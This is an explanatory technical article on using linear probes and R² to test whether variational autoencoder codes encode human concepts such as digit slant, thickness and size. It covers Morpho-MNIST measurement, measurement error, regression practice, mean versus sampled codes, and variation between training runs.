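# Linear probes as a test of whether a variational autoencoder encodes human concepts

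## What the test is and the four claims it is used to support

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks. One compresses data, usually images, into short lists of numbers, and the other rebuilds the data from them. The people who train a VAE do not decide what each number represents. In a VAE trained on handwritten digits, one number may track the slant of the digit, another the thickness of the stroke, and another a mixture with no ordinary name. Researchers use linear probes to test whether the numbers encode a concept, meaning a property that a person would name. They measure the concept on every image, fit a linear regression (the probe) that predicts the measurement from the numbers, and report R², the share of the concept's variance that the regression accounts for.

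People often describe a high R² with a sentence like "the model has learned slant". That sentence can mean at least four different things, and the regression directly tests only some of them. Telling them apart requires knowing roughly what the two networks do.

### How a VAE works

The design comes from Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. One network, the encoder, takes an image x and returns a Gaussian distribution, where an ordinary autoencoder would return a single point. For each entry j of the list, the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ, and both depend on the image. The entries vary independently of each other within this Gaussian. A random draw from it then goes to the second network, the decoder:

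zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼ εⱼ, with each εⱼ drawn afresh from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Writing the draw this way puts all the randomness in ε, which does not depend on the networks' weights, so the training algorithm can compute how a small change in μ or σ would alter the result. The decoder turns z into a distribution over images. For black-and-white pictures, this distribution gives each pixel a probability of being white.

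Kingma and Welling call z a code, a term from coding theory. Each entry of the code is a coordinate. An image has a mean code, which is the centre μ of its Gaussian, and a sampled code, which is a random draw from that Gaussian. The decoder receives only sampled codes during training, but researchers often fit the probe to mean codes.

The last part is the prior, a fixed distribution over codes that does not depend on any image. It is usually the standard normal, in which the coordinates are independent and each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training penalizes each code's dependence on its image, measured relative to the prior. After training, drawing a code from the prior and decoding it produces a new image.

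Training adjusts both networks so as to maximise, averaged over the training images,

L = E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

Here q(z | x) is the encoder's Gaussian for the image, p(x | z) is the decoder's distribution over images, and p(z) is the prior. The first part is the reconstruction term, which is the log probability of the original image under the decoder's output, averaged over codes drawn from q(z | x). It is high when the decoder gives a high probability of white to the white pixels and a low one to the rest.

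The second part contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the Gaussian for this one image lies from the prior. With a standard normal prior it has a simple form:

KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²).

A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image adds nothing to this sum. Its value is pure noise, so it carries no information about the image. A coordinate with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 adds about 3.8 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats each coordinate as a noisy channel from encoder to decoder, and the average KL divergence as an upper limit on the information transmitted per image. A coordinate is active if its mean varies appreciably between images, and inactive if its distribution stays close to the prior.

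The factor β sets the weight of the penalty. In Kingma and Welling's original VAE, β is 1, and L is then a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to the image. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, made β adjustable and argued for values above 1. They hoped to get a disentangled code, in which each concept has its own coordinate. A larger β leaves less room for information in the code, so the rebuilt image tends to lose fine detail. Researchers measure disentanglement separately, with its own family of scores.

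The objective has no term for slant, thickness or size, but Burgess and colleagues give some reason to expect such concepts in the code. The penalty pushes the Gaussians of different images to overlap. Where two Gaussians overlap, a draw could have come from either image, and the resulting error is smallest if the two images look alike. Training therefore tends to place similar images close together in the code. A slightly thicker 7 looks much like the original, so thickness should change gradually as one moves through the code. However, this change need not follow a straight line, and a linear probe can detect only change that does.

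### The linear probe

Once training is over, the researcher freezes the VAE, encodes a set of images, and pairs each code z with the measured concept c. The probe predicts the concept by a weighted sum:

ĉ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d + b.

Fitting the probe means choosing the weights w and the constant b that minimize the squared error between ĉ and c. For a code with ten coordinates, this means fitting eleven numbers. R² compares the probe's error with the error of always guessing the average, so 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the average.

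The method began with classifiers and was later applied to VAEs. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) took networks that sort images into classes and, at each layer, fitted a separate linear classifier to predict the class from that layer's output. They compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. A probe has adjustable parameters of its own, but it must not influence what it measures, so no training signal flows back from it into the network. They also noted that the target need not be the class label. The test described here uses a measured quantity instead of the label and a regression instead of the classifier.

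Researchers have since applied probes to language models. *LPASS* (2025) describes the common setup, in which one probe after each layer is trained to predict something simple, such as the number of lines in a piece of code. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) includes regressions that use a language model's internal state to predict the release dates of songs, films and books, and the latitude and longitude of places.

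The test uses a linear probe because a more powerful one, such as a neural network, can do much of the computation needed to extract the concept. A neural network would usually predict better, but its success would be weaker evidence about the form in which the code holds the concept. Higgins and colleagues built their measure of disentanglement around a linear classifier for this reason. They wanted a classifier with no capacity for nonlinear disentangling.

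### Four claims behind one number

The sentence "the model has learned slant" may stand for any of the following.

1. The code contains the concept. Given the code, some procedure, however complicated, recovers the slant.
2. The concept can be read off linearly. A weighted sum of the coordinates gives the slant.
3. The concept has a coordinate of its own. One coordinate follows the slant, and the others do not.
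4. The decoder uses the information. The slant of the drawn digit depends on the part of the code from which the probe reads it.

A high R² on the whole code is direct evidence that the concept can be predicted linearly from the code, which means that the code contains information about the concept. The other inferences are problematic.

Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026) test the four claims separately in *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, using a VAE trained on highway manoeuvres whose code has ten coordinates. Their concepts are physical quantities such as a car's speed and its position across the lanes. They fit a small neural network to see whether the code contains a quantity in any form, a linear probe to see whether it encodes the quantity linearly, and a regression on each coordinate alone to see which coordinates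 encode it. Finally, they change coordinates by hand, decode the result, and measure how the trajectory changes.

**A code can contain a concept that a linear probe cannot read.** Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion printed as a hex dump of the image file's raw bytes. The dump contains at least as much information as the picture, but nobody could quickly find the lion in it. An example closer to the regression is a code whose first coordinate equals the digit's slant, negative for digits that lean left and positive for digits that lean right, with as many leaning one way as the other. Let the concept be how far the digit leans from upright, in either direction. Coordinate values of −1, 0 and 1 then correspond to concept values of 1, 0 and 1. Taking the absolute value of the coordinate recovers the concept perfectly, so the code contains it. But the best straight line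 through those three points is flat, so R² is 0.

**Linearly readable, but without a coordinate of its own.** Take slant s and thickness t, put both on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose that they are uncorrelated. Let the code be

z₁ = (s + t)/√2 and z₂ = (s − t)/√2.

The sum (z₁ + z₂)/√2 equals s exactly, so the probe reaches an R² of 1. But neither coordinate encodes slant alone, since each accounts for half the variance of slant and half the variance of thickness. If the decoder inverts the code correctly, raising z₁ makes the digit both lean and thicken.

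This example rotates the tidy code (s, t), but the same point holds for any rotation. If every code is rotated, rotating the probe's weights to match gives exactly the same predictions, so R² on the whole code stays the same and contains no information about the axes. The standard normal prior is also unchanged by rotation, and a decoder with the opposite rotation built into its first step would produce the same images. The axes are not quite arbitrary in a real VAE, because the encoder's Gaussian has independent noise along each of them, but how much that helps has to be measured.

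Trained models don't always use one coordinate per concept. Burgess and colleagues trained an ordinary VAE on pictures of a single blurred dot that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position, and the model spread those two quantities over four coordinates. Two models can also arrange the same concept differently. *translating between latent spaces*, a write-up from a 2022 research sprint, sets up a toy world of coloured circles in a row of ten cells. One description of this world gives the direction in which the blue circles move as its third entry, while another records the state of each cell, so finding that direction requires looking through all ten entries.

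**Information can be linearly readable but unused by the decoder.** The probe uses only the encoder's output, so replacing the decoder with one that draws the same image for every code would leave R² unchanged. Mammen and colleagues likewise write that a high R² "can coexist with information the decoder ignores".

The KL term penalizes any dependence of the code on the image, so the encoder does better to reduce a coordinate to noise if the decoder gains nothing from it. This makes large amounts of unused information unlikely in a well-trained VAE, but training can still leave small amounts. Suppose an inactive coordinate has standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.01 times the slant, with slant again scaled to standard deviation 1. That dependence adds an average of only 0.00005 nats per image to the KL penalty, so training puts almost no pressure on the encoder to remove it. The decoder can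 do next to nothing with this signal, because the noise is a hundred times larger. Mean codes leave out this noise, so a probe fitted to them gives the coordinate a weight of 100 and achieves an R² of 1.

Castro, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Morpho-MNIST*, a toolkit for measuring the shape of handwritten digits, make the same distinction between the direction from data to code and the direction from code to data. They argue that evidence about the first direction is weak evidence about the second unless one trusts the encoder to be highly accurate. Sugiura, in *Predicting Steerability in Generative Models*, uses the terms readability and controllability, and gives a small mathematical example in which the two differ even though the decoder does use the code. Let the concept equal z₁ · exp(z₂). A yes-or-no probe for whether the concept is positive needs only z₁ and is always right, since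 the exponential is always positive. The strength of the concept also depends on z₂, so setting it requires accounting for both coordinates. Evidence about the decoder has to come from changing codes and observing the outputs, as Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021) do in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*.

### Why small models of digits and sprites

Much of the work on this test uses two sets of simple images. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each, taken from databases of the American standards institute NIST. Its makers meant it for training classifiers, and it remains a standard first dataset in machine learning. dSprites contains 737,280 synthetic black-and-white images, 64 by 64 pixels each, of a single simple shape on a black background. Five factors determine each image: shape, scale, rotation, horizontal position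 and vertical position.

These autoencoders are useful mainly for research, since few people need better compression of such pictures. One advantage is that their codes are short. With ten coordinates, a researcher can fit a probe to each one, move each one by hand, and look at every result, which is impractical with the thousands of values in one layer of a large model. *Translating between latent spaces* adds the hope that simple concepts will be easier to identify in simple models, and that what researchers learn there will help with harder concepts in bigger ones.

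Castro and colleagues warn that findings about how one trained model arranges its code may not carry over to another dataset or architecture, or even to a second run of the same set-up. A score from a single VAE therefore describes only that VAE. Retraining on images this small takes little compute, so a researcher can train the model again from different random starting weights and check whether the score stays similar.

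The regression also requires the concepts to be expressed as numbers. For dSprites, the program that drew the images supplies them. MNIST includes only digit labels, so slant, thickness and size have to be measured from the pixels, and any measurement error affects R².

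## Measuring size, stroke thickness and slant

Morpho-MNIST measures the stroke length, stroke thickness, slant, width and height of each handwritten digit. Castro and colleagues left out more intricate measurements because they expected them to overlap with these five and to be noisy, given how few pixels the original images have.

### From pixels to a skeleton

A stroke in a 28-by-28 image is a few pixels wide, so counting its pixels would give only whole-number thicknesses, such as 2 or 3. The Morpho-MNIST procedure therefore starts by enlarging the image.

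1. Upscale the image by a factor of four, to 112 by 112 pixels, with an interpolation that fills in the new pixels smoothly. The grey pixels at the edge of a stroke hold information about where exactly the edge lies, and the larger image has room to show it.
2. Binarise: turn every pixel above half of the image's intensity range white and the rest black. The threshold follows each image's own range, so thin or faint digits survive.
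3. Compute the distance transform, which gives each white pixel its distance to the nearest point on the boundary of the digit.
4. Find the skeleton, the set of points that are equally far from two or more boundary points. It forms a thin line along the middle of the stroke and approximates the path of the pen.

Stroke length is the length of the skeleton, added up from each skeleton pixel to the next. A horizontal or vertical step counts as 1 and a diagonal step as about 1.41. Counting pixels instead would underestimate the length of a diagonal stroke by almost 30%.

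Thickness is twice the average of the distance transform along the skeleton. For a straight bar 12 pixels wide in the enlarged image, the skeleton runs about 6 pixels from either edge. Doubling that gives a thickness of about 12 pixels, and dividing by four gives about 3 pixels at the original scale. Because the formula averages over the whole skeleton, a digit with a heavy downstroke and a light upstroke gets a single value between the two.

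### Slant and the leaning box

Slant does not need the skeleton. It comes from how the ink spreads around its centre. Let xᵢⱼ be the intensity of the pixel in column i and row j, and let ī and j̄ be the coordinates of the centre of the ink. Then

S₁₂ = Σ xᵢⱼ (i − ī)(j − j̄) and S₂₂ = Σ xᵢⱼ (j − j̄)²,

slant = arctan(−S₁₂ / S₂₂).

S₂₂ measures the vertical spread of the ink, and S₁₂ measures whether the ink drifts sideways from row to row. Rows are numbered from the top, so when a digit leans right, its upper ink has low j and high i. This makes S₁₂ negative, and the minus sign in the ratio −S₁₂/S₂₂ makes the slant positive. With S₁₂ = −30 and S₂₂ = 100, the ratio is 0.3 and the slant is arctan(0.3), or 16.7 degrees to the right. The ratio is also the slope of the line that best predicts the ink's horizontal position from its height, so the ink moves 0.3 pixels to the right on average for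 each pixel upwards.

This angle describes a shear, in which each row slides sideways and stays horizontal. It differs from the angle of a rotation, which Castro and colleagues give as ½ arctan(2S₁₂ / (S₂₂ − S₁₁)), where S₁₁ is the horizontal spread. In the example above, ignoring the sign, the rotation formula gives 22.5 degrees if S₁₁ is 40 and 31.7 degrees if S₁₁ is 70, while the shear angle is 16.7 degrees in both cases. Two researchers who probe for "slant" can therefore be predicting different quantities.

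The shear formula's result also depends on the digit's shape. A 7 like those on a digital clock, 10 pixels wide and 20 tall, has a horizontal bar on top and a vertical stem at the right. Most people would call it upright, but the formula gives about −13.5 degrees, a clear lean to the left, because the bar puts ink at the upper left.

To measure width and height, Morpho-MNIST fits a parallelogram whose top and bottom are horizontal and whose sides lean at the measured slant. An upright box would count slant as extra width, about 6 pixels for a digit 20 pixels tall with a slope of 0.3. The parallelogram spans the middle 98% of the ink in each direction, so a few stray pixels hardly affect it.

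### What counts as size

Anyone who probes for size has to choose a definition, because none of the five measurements is simply "size". Suppose a digit is a stroke 40 pixels long and 2 pixels thick that fills a box 10 pixels wide and 20 tall. Its ink area is roughly the stroke's length times its thickness. The table compares two ways of making the digit bigger.

| Definition of size | Original | Stroke thickened to 3 pixels | Whole digit enlarged by 10% |
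|---|---|---|---|
| Ink area | 80 | 120 | 96.8 |
| Bounding-box area | 200 | 231 | 242 |
| Height | 20 | 21 | 22 |
| Scale parameter of a drawing program | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |

A thicker pen raises the ink area by half without changing the scale parameter. If a VAE's code held the stroke thickness and nothing else about the shape, a probe for ink area could still score well on digits of similar stroke length. A reader told that "the model encodes size" would expect the code to separate large digits from small ones, which this code could not do. A high score for bounding-box area is better evidence of such separation, although in MNIST this area mostly reflects width, since the digits differ little in height.

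*The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (2026) uses ink density, the mean pixel intensity of an MNIST image after normalisation. Ink density is proportional to ink area in a purely black-and-white image, but in a greyscale image it also rises with the brightness of the stroke. A faint 3 and a bright 3 with the same outline can therefore have different ink densities, even if they have the same area after binarising.

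Published descriptions do not always make clear which measure of size they use. In *LeapFactual*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) list area with width and height as dimensions of a bounding box, but a reader could easily take it to mean the area covered by ink. They used the official Morpho-MNIST code to check how well a digit keeps its style when a method turns it into a different digit. A VAE encodes the image into 32 numbers, the method changes those numbers until a classifier assigns the new label, and the decoder turns the result into an image. They then measured the new digit and an unaltered reconstruction of the old one, and expressed each difference as a fraction of the old value. For their own method, the average relative difference was 0.08 for thickness, 0.03 for height, 0.21 for width and 2.50 for slant.

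Much of the high relative error for slant may come from dividing by values close to zero, since many digits are nearly upright. A change from 1 to 4 degrees counts as a relative error of 3, while a change from 20 to 23 degrees counts as 0.15. This affects the ranking of methods less, and the two competing methods did worse, at 3.46 and 4.37. R² avoids the problem because it divides by the variance of slant over the whole dataset.

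### Measured concepts and exact factors

The concepts in dSprites need no measuring because their values are known exactly, and researchers still build datasets like this. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) introduces SVG-World, which has 10,000 computer-drawn scenes in each of two visual styles. Both styles use the same list of exact quantities, such as object positions, so a researcher can check whether a probe reads a quantity from the same direction of the code when the style changes.

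Factors set by the program that draws an image have no measurement error, but the image may not reveal them. For example, rotating a square by 90 degrees changes the program's rotation value but not the picture, so no latent code computed from the picture can distinguish the two values. The image always determines a Morpho-MNIST measurement exactly, because the measurement is computed from the image, but it may differ from the property a person has in mind.

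The definition of size matters less for dSprites than for handwriting. dSprites has six scale settings from 0.5 to 1, and a shape's area grows with the square of its scale. Over that range, a linear function of scale explains 99% of the variance in squared scale, so a probe would score almost the same for scale as for area if every image showed the same shape. With several shapes, area also depends on the shape.

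Researchers can also use Morpho-MNIST to make digits with chosen properties. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, built four datasets of coloured digits with it. They set the digit, thickness, intensity, foreground colour and background colour, and decided which of these would influence which. They then trained generative models on the images, changed one property at a time, and measured the others in the output. In a dataset where thickness influences intensity, they raised or lowered the thickness and calculated how probable the measured intensity was under the true relation. The log-likelihood was −7.03 for a model that held intensity fixed and −4.17 for one that adjusted it according to the associations in the data (higher is better).

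Ibrahim and colleagues measured thickness and intensity with the Morpho-MNIST tools. They measured the digit and the two colours with separate networks, trained on images in which all the properties varied uniformly. This variation matters because if every 3 in the training images were red, a network could learn to classify any red digit as a 3. A fixed formula cannot learn such a shortcut, though it can still be systematically wrong, as with the upright 7.

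### How measurement error limits R²

Suppose that the true thickness of the digits has a standard deviation of 0.8 pixels, and that each measurement adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.2 pixels. Suppose also that this error is independent of the true thickness and of the code. The variances are then 0.64 and 0.04, and the measured thickness has a variance of 0.68. Even a probe that predicts the true thickness perfectly will miss the error, so its score is

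R² = 1 − 0.04/0.68 = 0.64/0.68 ≈ 0.94.

Noise in the measurements lowers a weaker probe's R² by the same proportion. If the probe explains 80% of the variance in true thickness, its R² against the measurements is 0.8 × 0.94, or about 0.75. R² doesn't change if every measurement is off by the same amount or is 10% too large, because the probe's constant term and weights can adjust to match.

The limit depends on the spread of the concept as much as on the error. Among digits of similar thickness, with a true standard deviation of 0.4 pixels, the same error would lower the limit to 0.16/0.20, or 0.80. Slant in USPS is an extreme case because the makers of this older set of handwritten digits had already straightened them. Castro and colleagues left slant out of their USPS measurements because the remaining variation was only about one degree either way. If the measurement error were also one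 degree, the limit would be about 0.5. With a true spread of 15 degrees, it would be above 0.99. A low score for slant on straightened digits would therefore be weak evidence that the VAE fails to encode slant.

The calculated limit of 0.94 on R² holds only if the code has no information about the measurement error. Morpho-MNIST works from the same pixels that the encoder receives, so its errors are also functions of the image, and the code may contain information about them. For example, the clock-style 7 gets the same false slant of −13.5 degrees every time. If the probe can tell from the code that an image shows such a 7, it can predict the false slant too. R² can then rise above the limit, in principle as far as 1, but part of the score will come from predicting a fault in the formula. Other errors are less regular, and a code of ten numbers is unlikely to contain information about them.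 For instance, a slight change in one edge pixel can push it across the binarising threshold and shift the skeleton a little.

A measurement that can be computed from an image is not necessarily easy to learn. Castro and colleagues trained four kinds of model to predict measured thickness from the pixels, using a mixture of ordinary, thinned and thickened digits. The best, a convolutional network, had a typical error of 0.279 pixels, and the worst, which averaged over the most similar training images, had 0.467. These errors combine irregularities in the measurement with whatever the models failed to learn, so they cannot be used to estimate the measurement error.

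A more direct way to estimate measurement error is to measure the same digit before and after a change that should not affect the concept. The image can be shifted by a fraction of a pixel, or enlarged by a factor of five instead of four, with the result divided accordingly. A whole-pixel shift doesn't help because the whole digit moves together, so the measurements are the same. If the two errors are independent and equally large, the difference between the measurements has twice the variance of a single error. A standard deviation of 0.28 pixels in the differences therefore implies a typical error of 0.28/√2, or 0.2 pixels. The correlation between the two sets of measurements directly gives the limit on R², here about 0.94.

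This estimate can be too high or too low. Shifting an image by a fraction of a pixel blurs it slightly, which may add error that the original measurement did not have. Faults that affect both measurements equally cancel out of the difference, so the upright 7 would measure −13.5 degrees both times and the estimate would show no error. To find such faults, a researcher needs digits whose slant or thickness is known independently, such as ones drawn by a program with a chosen stem angle and pen width.

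## Fitting the probe and computing R²

Once every image has a measured value of the concept, the rest of the test is an ordinary regression.

1. Freeze the VAE, so that nothing in the later steps can change the encoder.
2. Encode a set of images, preferably ones that the VAE did not train on, and store each code next to the measured concept.
3. Divide the images at random into a fitting set, a tuning set and a test set. With 10,000 images, a split of 6,000, 2,000 and 2,000 is reasonable.
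4. Find the weights and the constant that minimise the squared error on the fitting set. Ridge regression is a common variant that adds a penalty λ(w₁² + … + w_d²) to the squared error and so keeps the weights small. To choose λ, fit the probe with several values and keep the one with the lowest error on the tuning set.
5. Compute R² on the test set, once, after making every other choice.
6. Train the VAE again from several random seeds (the numbers that fix its starting weights and the order of its training images), repeat the first five steps each time, and report the average R² and its spread.

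With ten coordinates and thousands of images, least squares and ridge regression give nearly the same probe. The ridge penalty matters more when the code has many coordinates relative to the number of images, or when some coordinates nearly duplicate others.

If the dataset contains altered copies of the same image, such as the thinned and thickened versions of a digit that Morpho-MNIST can produce, a random split should keep all versions of that image in the same set. Otherwise the probe is tested partly on digits that were also used to fit it.

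### Working out R²

Suppose that the test set has five digits with true thicknesses of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 pixels, and that the probe predicts 2.5, 3, 3.5, 5 and 5.5. The errors are 0.5, 0, −0.5, 0 and −0.5, and their squares add up to 0.75. Always predicting the mean, 4, would give errors whose squares add up to 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. Therefore

R² = 1 − 0.75/10 = 0.925.

Some researchers instead report the squared correlation between predictions and true values, and may also call it R². The two values can differ widely, as they do for the same five digits.

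| Predictions | Sum of squared errors | R² | Squared correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 3, 3.5, 5, 5.5 | 0.75 | 0.925 | 0.955 |
| The same, plus 1 | 4.75 | 0.525 | 0.955 |
| The same, plus 2 | 18.75 | −0.875 | 0.955 |
| 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 40 | −3 | 1 |

The squared correlation is the R² that the predictions would get after the shift and rescaling that best fit the test images. It therefore does not penalize a constant error, a wrong scale or a reversed sign. In the last row, the squared correlation is 1 although the probe predicts that the thinnest digit is the thickest.

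When a probe is fitted by least squares with a constant, R² and the squared correlation are identical on the fitting set and usually close on test images from the same source. A large gap suggests that the test images differ systematically from the fitting images, or that there was a mistake in the fitting, such as leaving out the constant. The coordinates of a VAE's code usually average about 0, so a probe without a constant predicts thicknesses that also average about 0. If the probe were otherwise perfect, each of the five predictions would be 4 pixels too low, giving a squared correlation of 1 and an R² of −7.

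R² on test images is negative whenever the probe does worse than always predicting the test mean. This is possible because R², despite its name, is not computed as a square. Slightly negative values are normal for a code with no linear information about the concept, because the probe can then do no better than predict the mean of the fitting set. If that mean is 4.2, and the test values have a mean of 4 and a variance of 2, the score is −0.02. A strongly negative score has another cause, such as a shift between the two sets of images or too few fitting images for the number of weights.

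### How many images the probe needs

A regression can fit noise, so even if the concept is unrelated to the code, the expected R² on the n images used for fitting is d/(n − 1), where d is the number of coordinates. After subtracting the mean, the n concept values form a vector in a space of n − 1 dimensions. The probe can match the part of this vector that lies in a d-dimensional subspace, and R² is that part's share of the vector's squared length. A vector of pure noise is equally likely to point in any direction, so the share is d/(n − 1) on average.

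If the code contains no information about a concept, the expected R² on the images used to fit the probe is 64/199, or 0.32, with 64 coordinates and 200 images. With 10 coordinates and 10,000 images, it is 0.001.

Weights that fit noise in one set of images make predictions worse on another. If the coordinates are normally distributed, the probe with 64 coordinates and 200 fitting images has an expected squared error on new images about 1.49 times that of guessing the mean, which corresponds to an R² of about −0.49. The distortion is smaller but still serious when the concept is partly readable. If the best possible linear probe would reach an R² of 0.5, a probe fitted to 200 images scores about 0.66 on those images and 0.26 on new ones. Ridge regression reduces the drop in accuracy on new images, and a larger fitting set removes most of it.

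A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of R². For roughly normal data and a true R² of 0.8, the standard error is about 0.025 with 200 test images and 0.004 with 10,000. With 200 images, a difference of 0.02 between the scores of two concepts would be little evidence of a real difference.

### Mean codes and sampled codes

The researcher also has to decide whether to fit the probe to mean codes or to sampled codes. Take a coordinate whose sampled values have a variance of 1 over the whole dataset. Let 0.2 of this be the encoder's noise, and let the mean, which supplies the remaining 0.8, be exactly equal to the concept. A probe on the mean code then scores 1. A probe on the sampled code has to predict the concept from a noisy copy, and its best score is

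R² = 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8.

Computing R² for the sampled codes requires fitting a new probe to them. The probe fitted to the mean codes has a weight of 1, so applying it to sampled codes keeps all the noise in its predictions. Its mean squared error is then 0.2 against a concept variance of 0.8, which gives an R² of only 0.75. The probe fitted to sampled codes learns a weight of 0.8, which reduces the noise.

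The choice between mean and sampled codes may matter little for classification. *Improving VAE-based Representation Learning* (2022) compares three inputs to a small neural network classifier: a sampled code, the most probable code (for a Gaussian, its mean), and the mean together with the standard deviation. Across four VAEs, the results differed by at most 1.5%. The choice can matter much more for regression on a weakly encoded concept. The inactive coordinate described earlier, with a mean of 0.01 times the slant and a standard deviation of 1, gives an R² of 1 on mean codes and 0.0001 on sampled codes.

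Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) drew attention to the gap between sampled and mean codes in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They trained more than 12,000 VAEs with six training objectives on seven datasets and measured total correlation, the amount of information that the coordinates share, which is zero if the coordinates are independent. Stronger regularisation generally lowered the total correlation of sampled codes, as intended, but generally raised that of mean codes. This was a problem because researchers mostly use the mean code to represent an image.

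Bonheme and Grzes (2021), in *Be More Active!*, traced the difference to inactive coordinates. They used 9,000 of the trained models that Locatello and colleagues had released, covering five kinds of VAE, six datasets, six regularisation strengths and 50 seeds for each combination. They then sorted the coordinates of each model by the variance of the encoder's Gaussian:

- A coordinate is active if this variance is close to 0 for all images.
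- It is passive, their word for inactive, if the variance is close to 1 for all images.
- It is mixed in any other case. Typically, such a coordinate is active for some images and passive for others.

"Close" meant that the average variance was within 0.1 of the target, and that the variance changed little from image to image.

Active coordinates were about equally correlated in mean and sampled codes. Most of the extra correlation in mean codes came from the passive coordinates, whose tiny means often varied with those of other coordinates. Bonheme and Grzes point out that training pushes these means towards zero but does not discourage correlation between them. Sampling hides the correlation. If two passive coordinates both have a mean of 0.01 times the slant, the correlation is 1 between their means but 0.0001 between their sampled values. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in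 Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) analyses the same discrepancy mathematically and reports it for two VAE variants designed to reduce total correlation.

Bonheme and Grzes also checked their sorting with a method closer to probing. They trained logistic regressions on 10,000 codes to predict the dSprites factors and tested them on 5,000 others. Given only the passive coordinates, the classifiers did no better than random guessing on sampled codes, but they beat guessing on mean codes by a margin that grew with β. In the mean codes, passive coordinates were even more useful than mixed ones. Faint signals like the one in the slant example therefore occur in trained models.

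Bonheme and Grzes still consider mean codes suitable for later tasks, but suggest removing the passive coordinates, especially for methods that are sensitive to highly correlated inputs. Linear regression is one such method. If a passive coordinate is nearly a scaled-down copy of an active one, many different pairs of weights give almost the same predictions, so the individual weights become unreliable even though R² hardly changes.

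An inactive coordinate can also raise R². In an earlier example, the code held the slant but gave an R² of 0 for the distance from upright. If the mean of an inactive coordinate were 0.01 times that distance, adding the coordinate to the probe would raise the score on mean codes to 1. The primary score is therefore usually best computed from the mean codes of active coordinates only. A second score, computed from sampled codes, shows how much the encoder's noise lowers the first.

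### Deciding which coordinates are active

*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) formally defines the division into precise and noisy coordinates. In a "polarized regime", each coordinate either carries information about the image with little noise or is almost pure noise that the decoder ignores. Real coordinates do not always fit clearly into one class, and different rules can classify the same coordinate differently.

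*On the Necessity and Effectiveness of Learning the Prior of Variational Auto-Encoder* (2019) uses a common rule that counts a coordinate as active if the variance of its mean across images exceeds 0.01. A coordinate whose mean has a variance of 0.05 and whose noise has a variance of 0.95 is active by this rule but passive by the rule of Bonheme and Grzes. The coordinate from the worked example, with a noise variance of 0.2, is active by the first rule and mixed by the second. A report on a probe should therefore give the rule and its threshold, and ideally say whether the score changes when a borderline coordinate is left out.

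### What standardising does to faint signals

Standardising the inputs, which often means dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, does not change the predictions of ordinary least squares. If a coordinate becomes 100 times larger, its weight becomes 100 times smaller. Least squares on mean codes can therefore use a faint signal with or without standardisation.

With ridge regression, scaling does matter, because a faint coordinate needs a large weight and the penalty grows with the square of the weight. Take again the coordinate whose mean is 0.01 times the slant, with 10,000 fitting images and a penalty of λ = 100. For a coordinate with standard deviation s, the penalty multiplies the ideal prediction by

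k = ns²/(ns² + λ), which gives R² = 1 − (1 − k)².

For the raw coordinate, ns² is 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, so k is 1/101 and R² is 0.02. After standardising, ns² is 10,000, k is 0.99 and R² is 0.9999, although the code contains the same information. Tuning λ would narrow the gap in this example, since a smaller penalty would fit the raw coordinate better. But the same λ applies to every coordinate in a code, and a value that regularises the others well may still shrink the weight on a low-variance coordinate too much.

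Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models*, observed this effect with classifiers. They ranked the coordinates by the entropy of their means, roughly how widely the means spread across images, and trained logistic regressions on the top one, the top two and so on. For VAEs trained on smallNORB, a standard image dataset, accuracy on the raw codes levelled off once the classifier had all the active coordinates, but accuracy on normalised codes kept rising as they added passive ones. The gains were small but consistent, and they conclude that a coordinate's collapse is often "a matter of scale".

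They measured accuracy, not R², so the size of the gain does not carry over to the regression test. Rescaling alone would not help an unpenalised logistic regression trained to its optimum, so the difference presumably came from a penalty or from incomplete training. The result is not evidence that the decoder uses these signals. Dropping the inactive coordinates before standardising the mean codes avoids the problem in ridge regression.

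### Variation between training runs

Locatello and colleagues trained 50 seeds for every setting to estimate how much the seed affects disentanglement scores. The training objective explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. The objective and the regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the authors attribute the rest to the seed. With a lucky seed, a poor setting often scored higher than a good setting with an unlucky one. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version of the study that adds photographs of a robotic arm, gives the same percentages.

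These figures do not apply directly to the R² of a probe on the whole code. Rotating the code leaves that R² unchanged but generally changes a disentanglement score, so the R² should vary less between seeds. The single-coordinate R² depends on the axes, so its variation between seeds is probably closer to that of the disentanglement scores.

In a more recent experiment, Sugiura reports the spread of R² itself, though across only three seeds. The models are β-TCVAEs, which penalise total correlation. They have ten latent coordinates and were trained on dSprites.

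| Concept | Mean R² | Standard deviation over three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.962 | 0.003 |
| Horizontal position | 0.958 | 0.041 |
| Perimeter | 0.933 | 0.000 |
| Vertical position | 0.909 | 0.103 |
| Distance from the centre ("radial position") | 0.844 | 0.135 |
| Scale | 0.818 | 0.009 |

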